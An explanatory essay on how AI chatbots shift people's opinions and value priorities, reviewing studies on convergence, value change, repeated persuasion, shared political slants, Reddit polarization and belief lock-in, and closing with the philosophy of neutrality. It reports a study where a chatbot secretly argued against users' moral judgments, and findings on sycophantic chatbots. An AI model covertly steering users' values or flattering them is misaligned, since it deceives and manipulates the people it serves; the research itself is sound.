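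The two studies measured different things, which could alone explain why their results disagree. In the decision experiment, the overall spread without a chatbot is a standard deviation of 1 by definition. If the two leaning groups were equally large and equally varied, a gap of 1.03 between them implies a standard deviation of 0.86 inside each group. With the gap reduced to 0.81, the overall spread would still rise if the standard deviation inside each group exceeded 0.91. An AI could therefore bring people with opposite leanings closer together while making opinion more varied overall. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their measure and the overall spread can move in opposite directions. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could check whether initial supporters and opponents of each proposal moved closer together, compared with the control group.

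The increase in spread is also much less certain than the fall in the gap. It was clear when the researchers compared opinions before and after the conversations, but less clear when they compared people who discussed policies with people who discussed travel. If the topic had made no difference, chance would still produce a contrast that large about 7% of the time. Discussing politics with an AI may spread opinions out a little, or part of the increase may have come from answering the same questions twice.

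The type of question could matter too. When a task has a correct answer, good information should move both those who guessed too high and those who guessed too low towards it. Opinions on taxes have no correct answer to converge on. But convergence was not clearly weaker in tasks that depended on people's preferences or involved moral choices, so correct answers can't fully explain it.

Party politics may still be different. Only one of the 30 tasks asked people how much they supported a policy, and the policy was a hypothetical one that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes toward four highly polarized political issues. An AI may not change how far apart people are on such issues, which would fit the unchanged party gap in *DeliberationBench*.

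Sycophancy looks like a weaker explanation for the extra spread. The ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment still produced convergence, although it was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models the researchers tested. A much more flattering version eliminated the convergence but didn't push people further apart. Differences in what people discussed may matter more. In the decision experiment, everyone with the same task weighed the same few considerations. In the policy conversations, people could steer the discussion, so two users with the same opinion might have learned different facts about a proposal and ended up further apart.

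The choice of baseline helps explain why other research on flattery sounds more alarming. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, 2025) found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to one designed to be the opposite. The comparison was not with people who had no AI to talk to. Both findings can be true, because a flattering chatbot may leave people less ready to reconsider than a critical one would, but more ready than they would have been alone.

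## Effects on values as distinct from opinions

Most experiments so far have measured people's opinions about particular policies, candidates or decisions. An AI that changed people's value priorities could alter many such opinions at once, by different amounts. The shop owner gave equality a weight of 0.4 and his freedom a weight of 0.6, and scored the wage rise at +5 for equality and −10 for freedom. If a chatbot led him to shift 0.1 of the weight from equality to freedom, his attitude would fall by 1.5 points. The same shift would lower the attitude of someone with the same weights who scored the wage rise at −4 for freedom by only 0.9 points.

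### How researchers measure values

Psychologists mostly use a theory by Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values and later divided them into 19. He arranged them in a circle with four large groups. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

| Group | Basic values | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation | Personal |
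| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement | Social |

Equality belongs to self-transcendence and freedom belongs to openness to change, so they are next to each other on the circle of values. The shop owner can care a great deal about both and only has to choose between them when a question such as the minimum wage comes up.

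The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire describes 57 people with various aims, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Almost everyone thinks almost every value is desirable, and some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates every description 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates them all 3. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from their scores, which leaves only the relative importance of each value.

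Subtracting each person's average rating makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose somebody rates all four groups of values 4, and later raises self-enhancement to 5. If the groups are equally large, the average rating rises to 4.25. Self-enhancement then scores +0.75, and the other three groups each fall from 0 to −0.25, although the person cares about them as much as before.

### Lasting priorities and active values

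An adult's ranking of values usually changes slowly. Larger changes come in adolescence, or with events such as migration or becoming a parent. But a situation can make a value *active* for a short time, so that it influences a judgment more than usual. For example, a song can make someone think about pleasure even if pleasure matters little to them. On a questionnaire given just then, they will probably rate pleasure higher than they would have the day before.

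A questionnaire given right after a chat can't show whether a change in values will last. Brief changes still matter, because the values on a person's mind during a decision best predict what they choose.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, mostly with university students. Many succeeded, at least for a short time. In one, students spent 30 minutes on tasks such as reading about the benefits of helping others and writing a persuasive essay about them. Their self-transcendence rose by about half a standard deviation, and most of the increase remained four weeks later. All 25 experiments deliberately promoted particular values or used some other strong influence, such as thoughts of death or, in one case, six months in a simulated space station.

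### Chatbots that recommended nothing

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's priorities without being instructed to. The same 200 US adults completed three rounds, each time reading a real request for advice from Reddit, writing their own advice and answering a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire. All three requests set personal interests against ties to other people. For example, one came from somebody choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where they and their partner liked living.

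People encountered AI only in the second round. The researchers randomly assigned 150 of them to discuss the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The researchers told each model to act as a thinking partner and not to promote any value, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated considerations already in the request.

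The main measure was a personal-focus score:

personal focus = average rating of the 7 personal items − average rating of the 10 social items

A score of zero means the personal and social sides matter equally. All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the second round, personal focus had risen more among people who chatted than among people who read the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Rating three of the seven personal items one point higher, with no other changes, would shift a person's score by 0.43 points. The three models' effects were too similar to tell apart. They ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as the effects in many experiments designed to change values.

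Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that contains achievement and power. The relative score for self-transcendence fell largely because people's average rating had risen. Their actual ratings of self-transcendence fell by 0.2 points at most, so they still cared about others.

By the third round, when nobody used AI, the chat groups' differences from the fixed-text group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, well within the range of chance. However, the average priorities of each chat group were still about 60% as far from their starting point as they had been just after the chat. Between the second and third rounds, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chat groups and rose by 0.11 in the fixed-text group, so about a third of the convergence came from the fixed-text group moving in the direction the chat groups had moved earlier. Writing advice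 about three such dilemmas, or answering value questions repeatedly, may have moved everybody a little.

### Who moved, and whether they became more alike

Rahman and colleagues could not predict who would shift most. Seven ratings of the AI, including trust, likeability and intelligence, together accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in the shifts, an amount that could be due to chance. The amount of text the AI wrote didn't predict the shifts either. In the Canadian election experiment, by contrast, trust in AI was the best predictor of who changed their preference.

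The researchers also measured how far each person's scores on the four groups of values were from the average for their condition. Straight after the chats, this spread had not clearly changed. By the third round, it had fallen by 8% to 22% in the chat groups and risen by about 12% in the fixed-text group. The difference between the chat and fixed-text groups was clear for ChatGPT and Gemini but not quite clear for Claude.

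People's scores can become more alike in how strong their priorities are or in which values they put first. Someone who scores +1.0 on self-transcendence and −1.0 on self-enhancement ranks the two groups of values in the same order as someone who scores +0.3 and −0.3, but has much stronger priorities. The people who had talked to the chatbots became more alike in how strong their priorities were, but there was no sign that they became more alike in which values they put first. Just after the chats, their rankings had, if anything, become slightly more varied.

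People's advice followed a similar pattern. It shared more words with their own chat than with another person's chat with the same model about the same request, but different people's advice did not become more alike. The researchers did not score which option people recommended, so nobody knows whether the shift in priorities changed their recommendations.

### What made the difference

The comparison between chatting and reading doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. People who chatted spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round, and the extra time thinking about somebody's career may alone have made them more focused on achievement. The chatbots, unlike the fixed text, could also raise new considerations.

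Rahman and colleagues think the models' leanings are a likely cause. Earlier tests found that commercial models tend to express the values of rich Western countries, where people give relatively more weight to personal interests. But the researchers did not check whether the replies in their experiment emphasised personal interests more than social ones.

The baseline is a bigger problem when applying the results to people who simply read an answer. Every participant saw AI-written text in the second round, so the experiment cannot show how fixed text affects people compared with no AI at all. If the fixed text had raised personal focus by 0.2 points, ChatGPT's full effect would be 0.63 points. If it had lowered personal focus by 0.2 points, the full effect would be 0.23 points.

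### A broadcast designed to change a city's values

The closest earlier case of one message reaching a mixed public is a 1979 television programme. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes how the researchers made the half-hour programme to change viewers' values and tested its effects. The local stations of all three big US networks showed it in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State at 7.30 pm on 27 February. The researchers used Yakima, a similar area where it was not shown, for comparison.

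The programme used a list of 18 values that people rank by importance. It focused on freedom, equality and "a world of beauty", which stood for concern about the environment. One of the presenters, the actor Ed Asner, told viewers that Americans ranked freedom third and equality twelfth. He asked whether this meant Americans cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited viewers to compare their own rankings.

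Milton Rokeach had developed this method with college students. *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972) tested variations of it. In one of them, students ranked equality higher over the next six weeks but did not become more favourable to civil rights. Changing someone's values does not necessarily change the attitudes that seem to follow from them.

The television researchers therefore measured behaviour as well. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Experiment leaves no doubt about television's power to influence moral values*, operators phoned 1,699 viewers immediately after the broadcast. Over the following weeks, these viewers received seemingly unrelated letters asking for support from a theatre group for black children, a women's college sports programme and an environmental campaign. People who had watched without interruption responded much more favourably and gave more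 money than those who had not. The researchers concluded that half an hour of television could affect many people's beliefs and behaviour for weeks or months.

The difference between the two kinds of viewer is weaker evidence than it looks, because viewers chose whether to watch to the end. People who already cared about racial equality were probably more likely both to keep watching and to donate to the theatre group. Comparing everyone in the Tri-Cities with everyone in Yakima avoids this problem, but with only two places, a local event could also produce a difference. The newspaper compares viewers by how they watched, not by party, race or income, so it doesn't show whether the programme affected some of these groups more than others.

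People's rankings of individual values also vary even without a programme to change them. According to *The Relationship of Forgiveness and Values with Meaning in Life*, when 250 people ranked Rokeach's 18 values twice, the correlation between their first and second rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.88, depending on the value. A shift in one of the less stable values may therefore be due to chance alone.

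### Moral judgments two weeks later

The longest-lasting shifts in an AI experiment of this kind come from a chatbot that was trying to persuade people. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people at a Hong Kong university to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then had eight five-minute chats in Chinese. In four of them, the chatbot discussed one of the acts and secretly argued against the person's rating, for a lower one if it was above 5 and a higher one if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

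| Chat | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| For a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People's ratings moved in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for and stayed there for two weeks, while ratings after the neutral chats did not clearly change. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

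But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The neutral chats followed both high and low ratings, so averaging them could hide this drift. Teng and colleagues also analysed the neutral chats separately by starting rating. Straight after the chats, only the ratings the chatbot had argued against had changed, so the immediate effect looks real.

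The effect after two weeks is less certain. Over that time, the high ratings given after neutral chats fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, and they did not directly test how much of it was left.

The experiment is also limited because it measured attitudes towards one manager's act, which are narrower than values. Somebody can judge him more leniently and still care about fairness as much as before. The comparison was with chats about pets, so the experiment does not show what effect an open discussion of the same act would have had.

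### Whether groups and cultures differ

Neither of these AI experiments compared value change between parties, age groups or cultures. Rahman and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, ethnicity and education only to describe the sample, which was too small to compare groups reliably. Judging by the precision of their results, a comparison of two equal groups, with the three chatbots pooled, would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in effect only if it was roughly 0.6 points or more. That is larger than the average effect of any of the chatbots.

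Comparing the two experiments also reveals little about culture. One used American participants, American models and a values questionnaire, while the other used participants in Hong Kong, a Chinese model instructed to persuade, and ratings of single acts. Any of these differences could explain a difference in the results.

Experiments without AI give some reason to expect that groups would differ. In one that Russo and colleagues review, people were reminded of their own death. Those who had mainly valued self-enhancement then gave more importance to self-transcendence than those who had put self-transcendence first. In another, people who identified with both Western and Chinese culture gave more importance to personal-focus values after seeing Western pictures and to social-focus values after seeing Chinese ones, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case. An AI answer might similarly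 activate different values depending on its cultural references.

It's hard to guess how a chatbot that encourages personal focus would affect people in a country where social values come first. People there have more room to move toward personal focus, but they might find the considerations it raises less relevant to their lives. Researchers could test this by giving the same answer to large samples in several countries, adding a comparison group that gets no AI text, and measuring everyone's values again some weeks later.

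## How small shifts add up, fade and spread

Whether a small shift in one experiment becomes a lasting change in a population depends on how often people ask the AI, how much of each shift remains, whether later answers push the same way, and whether readers pass the change on to others.

### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose 10% of workers and 10% of shop owners ask a chatbot about the minimum wage each month. The answer raises support by 5 points among the workers who read it and by 2 points among the owners. Average support then rises by 0.5 points a month across all workers and by 0.2 points across all owners. If *e* is a group's monthly shift and *r* is the share of its accumulated shift that survives to the next month, then:

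total this month = *r* × total last month + *e*

The total stops growing when each month's loss equals each month's gain, which happens at *e* ÷ (1 − *r*). With an *r* of 0.4, workers settle about 0.83 points above where they started and owners about 0.33 points above, a lasting difference of 0.5 points. Both groups get more than nine-tenths of the way there in three months. With an *r* of 0.9, workers settle 5 points above their start and owners 2 points above, a lasting difference of 3 points, but getting nine-tenths of the way takes almost two years.

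In the model, every answer adds as much as the one before, which cannot always be true. If the same 10% of workers ask every month and *r* is 0.9, each of them would have to gain 50 points, but workers started at 60 on a scale that ends at 100, which leaves room for only 40. The model also uses the same *r* for every month and both groups. Suppose instead that answers added 0.5 points a month to both groups, but workers kept 60% of their accumulated shift each month and owners kept 40%. Workers would settle at a gain of 1.25 points and owners at 0.83, so equal effects would move the groups apart.

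### How much remains after a month

An *r* of 0.4 is realistic for the first month after a conversation with a persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American voters in their study again more than a month after the chat. They estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference had lasted, or 25% if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original view. These estimates come from checking whether the people who moved most during the chat were still the furthest from their starting point. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups, which is a cleaner test, gave a similar figure of 26%, but the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

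Just after the chats, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. A month later, that difference was still 3.0 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot's 2.2-point advantage in votes for Trump had fallen to zero. Both follow-up figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so they are too imprecise to show that one candidate's gains lasted longer.

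How long an answer's effect lasts may depend on what the answer contains. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) combined 18 experiments that questioned people again after about ten days, and found that 44% of the average effect remained. He distinguished information, which gives people new considerations, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to existing ones. In the experiments that mainly supplied information, 58% of the effect remained, compared with 18% in those whose effects he expected to fade fastest, most of which only brought an existing consideration to mind.

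Coppock sorted the experiments himself and registered his predictions in advance for only ten of them. Still, his result suggests that an answer that teaches readers something about wage law will affect them for longer than one that only makes them think harder about equality. His result also fits the experiment on value priorities, in which the difference between chatting and reading had disappeared by the next round.

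One of Coppock's experiments raises a problem for the accumulation model. After people read newspaper opinion articles, 52% of the effect remained at 10 days and 50% at 30 days. If the effect had kept fading at the rate of the first 10 days, only about 14% would have remained at 30. Part of a shift seems to fade within days while the rest lasts much longer, so it is hard to predict the second month from a one-month follow-up. The table shows how much this matters.

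| How much of each monthly shift survives | Workers (+0.5 a month) | Owners (+0.2 a month) | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% from each month to the next | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 40% after one month, then 90% of that from each month to the next | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% from each month to the next | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A follow-up after one month would show 40% of the original shift remaining in both of the top two rows, even though the lasting difference is three times as large in one row as in the other.

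### Testing whether repeated messages add up

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure directly how the effects of repeated persuasion add up. In each of two surveys a week apart, people read an article about legalising marijuana in the style of the left-leaning channel MSNBC or the right-leaning Fox News, or an article about grocery shopping. With 1,192 people spread over nine combinations of articles, the results were too imprecise to be useful. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from five times the effect of one in the opposite direction to almost six times the effect of one in the same direction.

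The researchers calculated that a reliable test would need about 12,000 people for the simplest design and 36,000 for the full one, even if a second Fox article had as much effect as the first. If the second article had less effect, which they think is more likely, the test would need more people. The assumption that shifts add up is therefore plausible but almost untested.

### Slants that products share

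Shifts accumulate only if later answers push in the same direction. Suppose four equally popular chatbots each slant their readers' views by 1 point, in unrelated directions. The slants will partly cancel out, and average opinion will typically be off by about half a point. If all four slant the same way, it will be off by a full point, and adding more chatbots with the same slant won't reduce the error. Unrelated slants can still do harm, because the views of people who stick to different chatbots will drift apart.

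In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured how similar such slants are. They combined 212 political issues with 3,916 kinds of writing request, such as "write a blog about", all taken from real conversations with chatbots, to make 2.49 million prompts. In November 2024 they ran a subset of the prompts on eight models from four developers. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, then rated how far each reply, including its own, favoured or opposed the issue.

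When the prompt was neutral, each model took one particular stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. That stance was neutral on many issues, such as the ethics of abortion, but the models consistently supported other things that divide the public, such as gender-inclusive language. The models also agreed with one another. The researchers scored the difference between each pair of models from 0 (both took every stance equally often) to 1 (they never took the same stance). The most different pair scored an average of 0.02 across all the issues.

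The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models wrote critically.

The researchers had figures for American voters on 20 issues. On 17 of them, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. But the models clearly opposed the death penalty, while Democrats were almost evenly split on it, so the models were not simply repeating Democratic opinion. The voters had volunteered their opinions on a website, so they may not be typical of their parties.

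Users could usually get the other side by asking for it. When asked to write favourably, GPT-4o-mini mostly did so on 167 of the 212 issues, and when asked to write critically, it mostly did so on 197. A shared slant therefore mainly affects people who ask a neutral question. But the experiment tested essays, poems and other writing tasks, and answers to factual questions may slant less.

These models are now old, and evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites Sakhawat and colleagues, who found that 96.3% of models scored as left-libertarian on a popular political questionnaire, and Dormuth and colleagues, who found that models agreed more than 75% with left-wing parties on a German voting-advice quiz. But the paper itself argues that a model's apparent bias depends on the test, and that the same model can look progressive on abstract questions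 and centrist on concrete policies.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement between models. They asked nine models about 24 sensitive issues, and the models often took opposing sides. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. One product could therefore move public opinion in the two countries further apart, even if its slants cancelled out across all its users.

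### When readers pass it on

People who never ask a chatbot can still hear its arguments from someone who did. PoliSciData's *Beyond the Screen* summarises experiments on partisan media in which people who had seen the material persuaded others who had not. The size of this effect depended on whether they talked with people who shared their politics or with a mixed group.

Conversation increases the total effect of an answer, but it widens the gap between groups only when people talk within their own group. Suppose readers pass on a fifth of their own shift. If workers talk only to workers and owners only to owners, the monthly shifts of 0.5 and 0.2 points grow to 0.6 and 0.24, and with an *r* of 0.4 the lasting difference rises from 0.5 to 0.6 points. If workers talk only to owners and owners only to workers, the monthly shifts grow to 0.54 and 0.3, and the lasting difference falls to 0.4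 points.

### Online political discussion after ChatGPT's launch

People can also pass on AI text by posting it. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues studied 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026). They compared how comments changed after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 with how they had changed after the same date in 2021. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by whether its phrases were more common in speeches by Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

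After the launch, comments by liberal authors moved 0.003 points to the left compared with the year before, and those by conservative authors moved 0.003 points to the right. Most comments score close to zero, so the researchers estimate that even this tiny shift would put a typical comment among the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments on both sides also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

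Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to sycophancy. Replies that looked AI-written tended to echo the post they answered, and most people reply to those who share their politics. The shift was about four times as large among people who commented rarely. Their writing also changed the most in ways that suggest AI use.

But nobody knows which comments people wrote with AI. The researchers' AI-text detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months they compared came before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT also became available to everyone at once, so there was no similar group without it for comparison. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates instead of the launch date, they found no such polarization. That makes the midterm elections of 8 November a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out events after the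 launch.

The way they sorted authors into liberals and conservatives is a bigger problem. They used comments from June to 1 December 2021, which includes the autumn they used as the "before" period for the comparison year. Some authors will have counted as liberal partly because they happened to use more liberal phrases than usual that autumn, so their comments would look less liberal in the winter even if nothing had changed.

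Suppose, with invented numbers, that liberal authors' true average stays at −0.007 but chance makes their measured average −0.010 in autumn 2021. Their comments then seem to move 0.003 points to the right in the comparison year and not at all in 2022. Subtracting the first change from the second gives a leftward shift of 0.003 after ChatGPT's launch, although nobody changed. The same would happen in reverse for conservatives, and the false shift would be largest among people who comment rarely, because chance affects their averages most. It is unclear how much of the reported polarization comes from this. Sorting authors by their comments from June to August 2021 alone would avoid the problem.

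The fall in hostility does not have this flaw, because hostility played no part in the sorting. But an election campaign had just ended in November 2022, but not in November 2021, which could also explain the calmer tone. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT caused either change. Wang and colleagues also stress that they measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believe.

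### When AI learns from the people it influences

AI companies train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If earlier models have shifted those people's views, the next model could learn that shift and strengthen it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will reduce the variety of people's beliefs and values and could entrench false beliefs.

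In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps collecting evidence, which is accurate on average but noisy. The AI has no human contact except through the users' stated beliefs, which it combines and reports back. Users treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The outcome depends on this product:

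number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Trust here means the share of another's stated confidence that a user or the AI accepts. The number of users, multiplied by their trust in the AI and the AI's trust in them, is the factor by which a belief's influence grows or shrinks each time it goes from the users to the AI and back. If this factor is below 1, the influence fades and the group eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens when trust on each side exceeds just 0.1.

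This result depends on users never realising that the AI is repeating them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities an AI gains without learning from people, could pull a population back from lock-in. They also note that people may trust each member of a large crowd less, so the product would not grow in proportion to the number of users.

They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four contentious topics. Opinions on each topic eventually clustered near one extreme. But the agents were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the simulation shows what the loop could do under conditions that favour it, not how real people behave.

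For real-world evidence, the researchers analysed *WildChat*, a collection of chats between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT's models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts.

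A new version could also attract different users or tasks. To check, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and found declines on all six of their measures after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically clear. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell. The evidence also concerns the concepts people typed about, and a population could discuss fewer topics while disagreeing about them as much as before. They suggest a firmer test in which a browser extension would randomly alter the chatbot answers people see, so that researchers could compare how their views develop.

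## Whether value neutrality is coherent for a whole population

A company that didn't want its AI to shift the public's values might promise neutral answers. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether governments could keep a similar promise to be neutral between their citizens' *conceptions of the good*, or ideas of what makes a life worth living. According to *Liberal neutrality on the good* (Arneson, 2003), supporters of state neutrality see it as religious tolerance extended to every disagreement about how to live.

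*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same principles apply to AI developers. It is less clear whether a company owes its users neutrality. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) argues that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to private individuals. Companies in the US also have free speech rights.

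### Neutral aims, reasons and effects

Patten defines several kinds of neutrality for states. The table applies three of them to a company that makes a chatbot.

| Kind of neutrality | The company breaks it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | it designs answers to make one conception of the good more or less successful | it trains the chatbot to win people over to religious faith |
| Justification | its basic reason is a judgment that one conception is better or worse than others | it does this because it thinks religious lives are better |
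| Effect | its answers make one conception more successful than at a suitable baseline, and it does nothing equivalent for the rivals | its answers happen to draw people towards religious faith |

Arneson pointed out in earlier work that an action can violate neutrality of aim or neutrality of justification without violating both. A company that tried to win converts only because believers buy more subscriptions would violate neutrality of aim but not neutrality of justification.

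Neutral intentions don't guarantee a neutral policy. Legislators might give the majority religion official status because they think more citizens will respect a state associated with it, even though they have no opinion on whether the religion is true and aren't trying to win it followers. Patten notes that their aim and justification are both neutral, yet an official religion is a textbook case of favouritism. Similarly, a company with no political goals could train its chatbot on answers that users rate highly and end up favouring the opinions of the users who rate the most answers.

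The American philosopher John Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in its aims but not in its effects. He considered neutrality of effect impracticable because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others, and no society can include them all. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state will die out in a free country. Schools that teach children their legal rights, including the right to leave their religion, may lead some children away from their parents' way of life even if no teacher wants that. Rawls thought such losses could be regrettable without being unjust.

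Will Kymlicka and Richard Arneson have argued that even the least controversial liberal policies have unequal effects. In Patten's summary, freedom to choose how to live makes it harder for boring or unpopular ways of life to flourish, and a fair distribution of money disadvantages people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't think anyone deserves special compensation for this, so they evidently don't accept a general duty to be neutral in effect. A few philosophers, such as Steven Wall, still prefer a version of neutrality of effect to neutrality of justification.

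Joseph Raz, another critic of neutrality, distinguished two things that a neutral state might have to equalise: people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold, and how likely they are to adopt one ideal rather than another (Iwasa, 2010, *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*). Wojciech Sadurski, who defends neutrality against Raz, thinks a state can realistically equalise the first, but that equalising the second is impossible and unnecessary. An AI that shifts people's value priorities affects which ideals they adopt, so keeping its effects neutral would require the second kind of equality, which even Sadurski considers impossible.

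### Six possible targets

Testing an AI for neutrality of effect requires deciding what should stay the same. The table lists six possibilities, with "change" meaning the difference from the baseline.

| Target | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | every person's change is zero |
| Fixed average | the changes add up to zero |
| Equal movement | the average change is the same in every group |
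| Fixed gap | the groups' averages stay the same distance apart |
| Fixed spread | the standard deviation of everyone's scores stays the same |
| Fixed majority | the same side of a yes-or-no question still has more than half |

An answer that moved nobody would meet all six. If two workers simply swapped opinions, the answer would still meet every target except "nobody moves". The other five targets are therefore consistent with one another, but only while each group's average stays where it was. Suppose workers are 60% of the readers and owners 40%, and their averages change by *a* and *b*:

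fixed average: 0.6 × *a* + 0.4 × *b* = 0

equal movement: *a* = *b*

Both equations hold only if *a* and *b* are zero, so any answer that moves a group's average misses at least one of these two targets.

In the next table, workers start with an average of 60 and owners with an average of 40, and each group has a standard deviation of 20. With groups of these sizes, the square of the overall spread is the square of the standard deviation within each group plus 0.24 times the square of the gap between the two averages.

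| What the answer does | Overall average | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 20 | 22.3 |
| Workers +2, owners −3 | 52 | 25 | 23.5 |
| Everyone +2 | 54 | 20 | 22.3 |
| Workers +2, owners −3, and the standard deviation in each group falls to 18.6 | 52 | 25 | 22.3 |

When workers rise by 2 points and owners fall by 3, the average doesn't move but the gap widens by 5. If each group also becomes more uniform, the spread stays the same too, and a company that checked only the average and the spread would miss the division between workers and owners. When everyone rises by 2 points, public opinion shifts but the gap and the spread don't change, so an AI that made every user put security a little further ahead of freedom would pass any test that only compared groups.

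The gap between two groups can stay the same size even when they move in opposite directions. If support started 20 points higher among workers than among owners, then fell by 20 points among workers and rose by 20 among owners, the gap would still be 20 points, but owners would now be more in favour.

A uniform shift in support can also change the result of a vote. Suppose people vote yes if their support is above 50. If 49% are above that line and another 4% are less than 2 points below it, raising everyone's support by 2 points increases the yes vote from 49% to 53%, enough to win. But if 70% of people score 80 and the rest score 20, an answer could lower everyone's support by 20 points without changing the result.

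Whether an answer meets the equal-movement target also depends on which groups the company compares. Suppose an answer moves people under 40 by 4 points and doesn't move older people at all. If half the workers and half the owners are under 40, each occupation moves by 2 points on average, so the answer meets the target by occupation but misses it by age. To meet it for every grouping, an answer would have to move every individual by the same amount. Whether the amounts are the same depends on the scale, since equal shifts in log-odds are usually unequal in percentage points.

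### Neutral compared with what?

All six targets need a baseline, and saying nothing isn't obviously neutral. Iwasa retells an example by Alan Montefiore in which two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. He may have been neutral, but the younger child has good reason to feel that his neutrality was unfair.

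For a chatbot, refusing to answer can have effects because people then do something else. The averages below are invented.

| What people get | Workers | Owners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A web search | 63 | 45 | 18 |
| The chatbot's answer | 64 | 43 | 21 |
| A refusal from the chatbot | 62 | 41 | 21 |

Compared with reading nothing, the chatbot's answer raises workers' support by 4 points and owners' by 3. Compared with a web search, it raises workers' support by 1 point and lowers owners' by 2. After a refusal, two-thirds of the workers search the web but only a fifth of the owners do, so refusing leaves the groups as far apart as answering does. Sending everyone to a search engine would narrow the gap, but it would also raise average support, and search engines now show many people an AI-written summary.

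Raz thought this problem had no solution. His example was Uruguay, which had no trade with either side during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that only one of them was short of. If not helping counts as hindering, Uruguay hindered that country by staying out. But most people would say Uruguay gave up its neutrality if it started sending military supplies to one side after the fighting began. Raz concluded that there are always several baselines that lead to different verdicts, and no rational grounds for preferring one.

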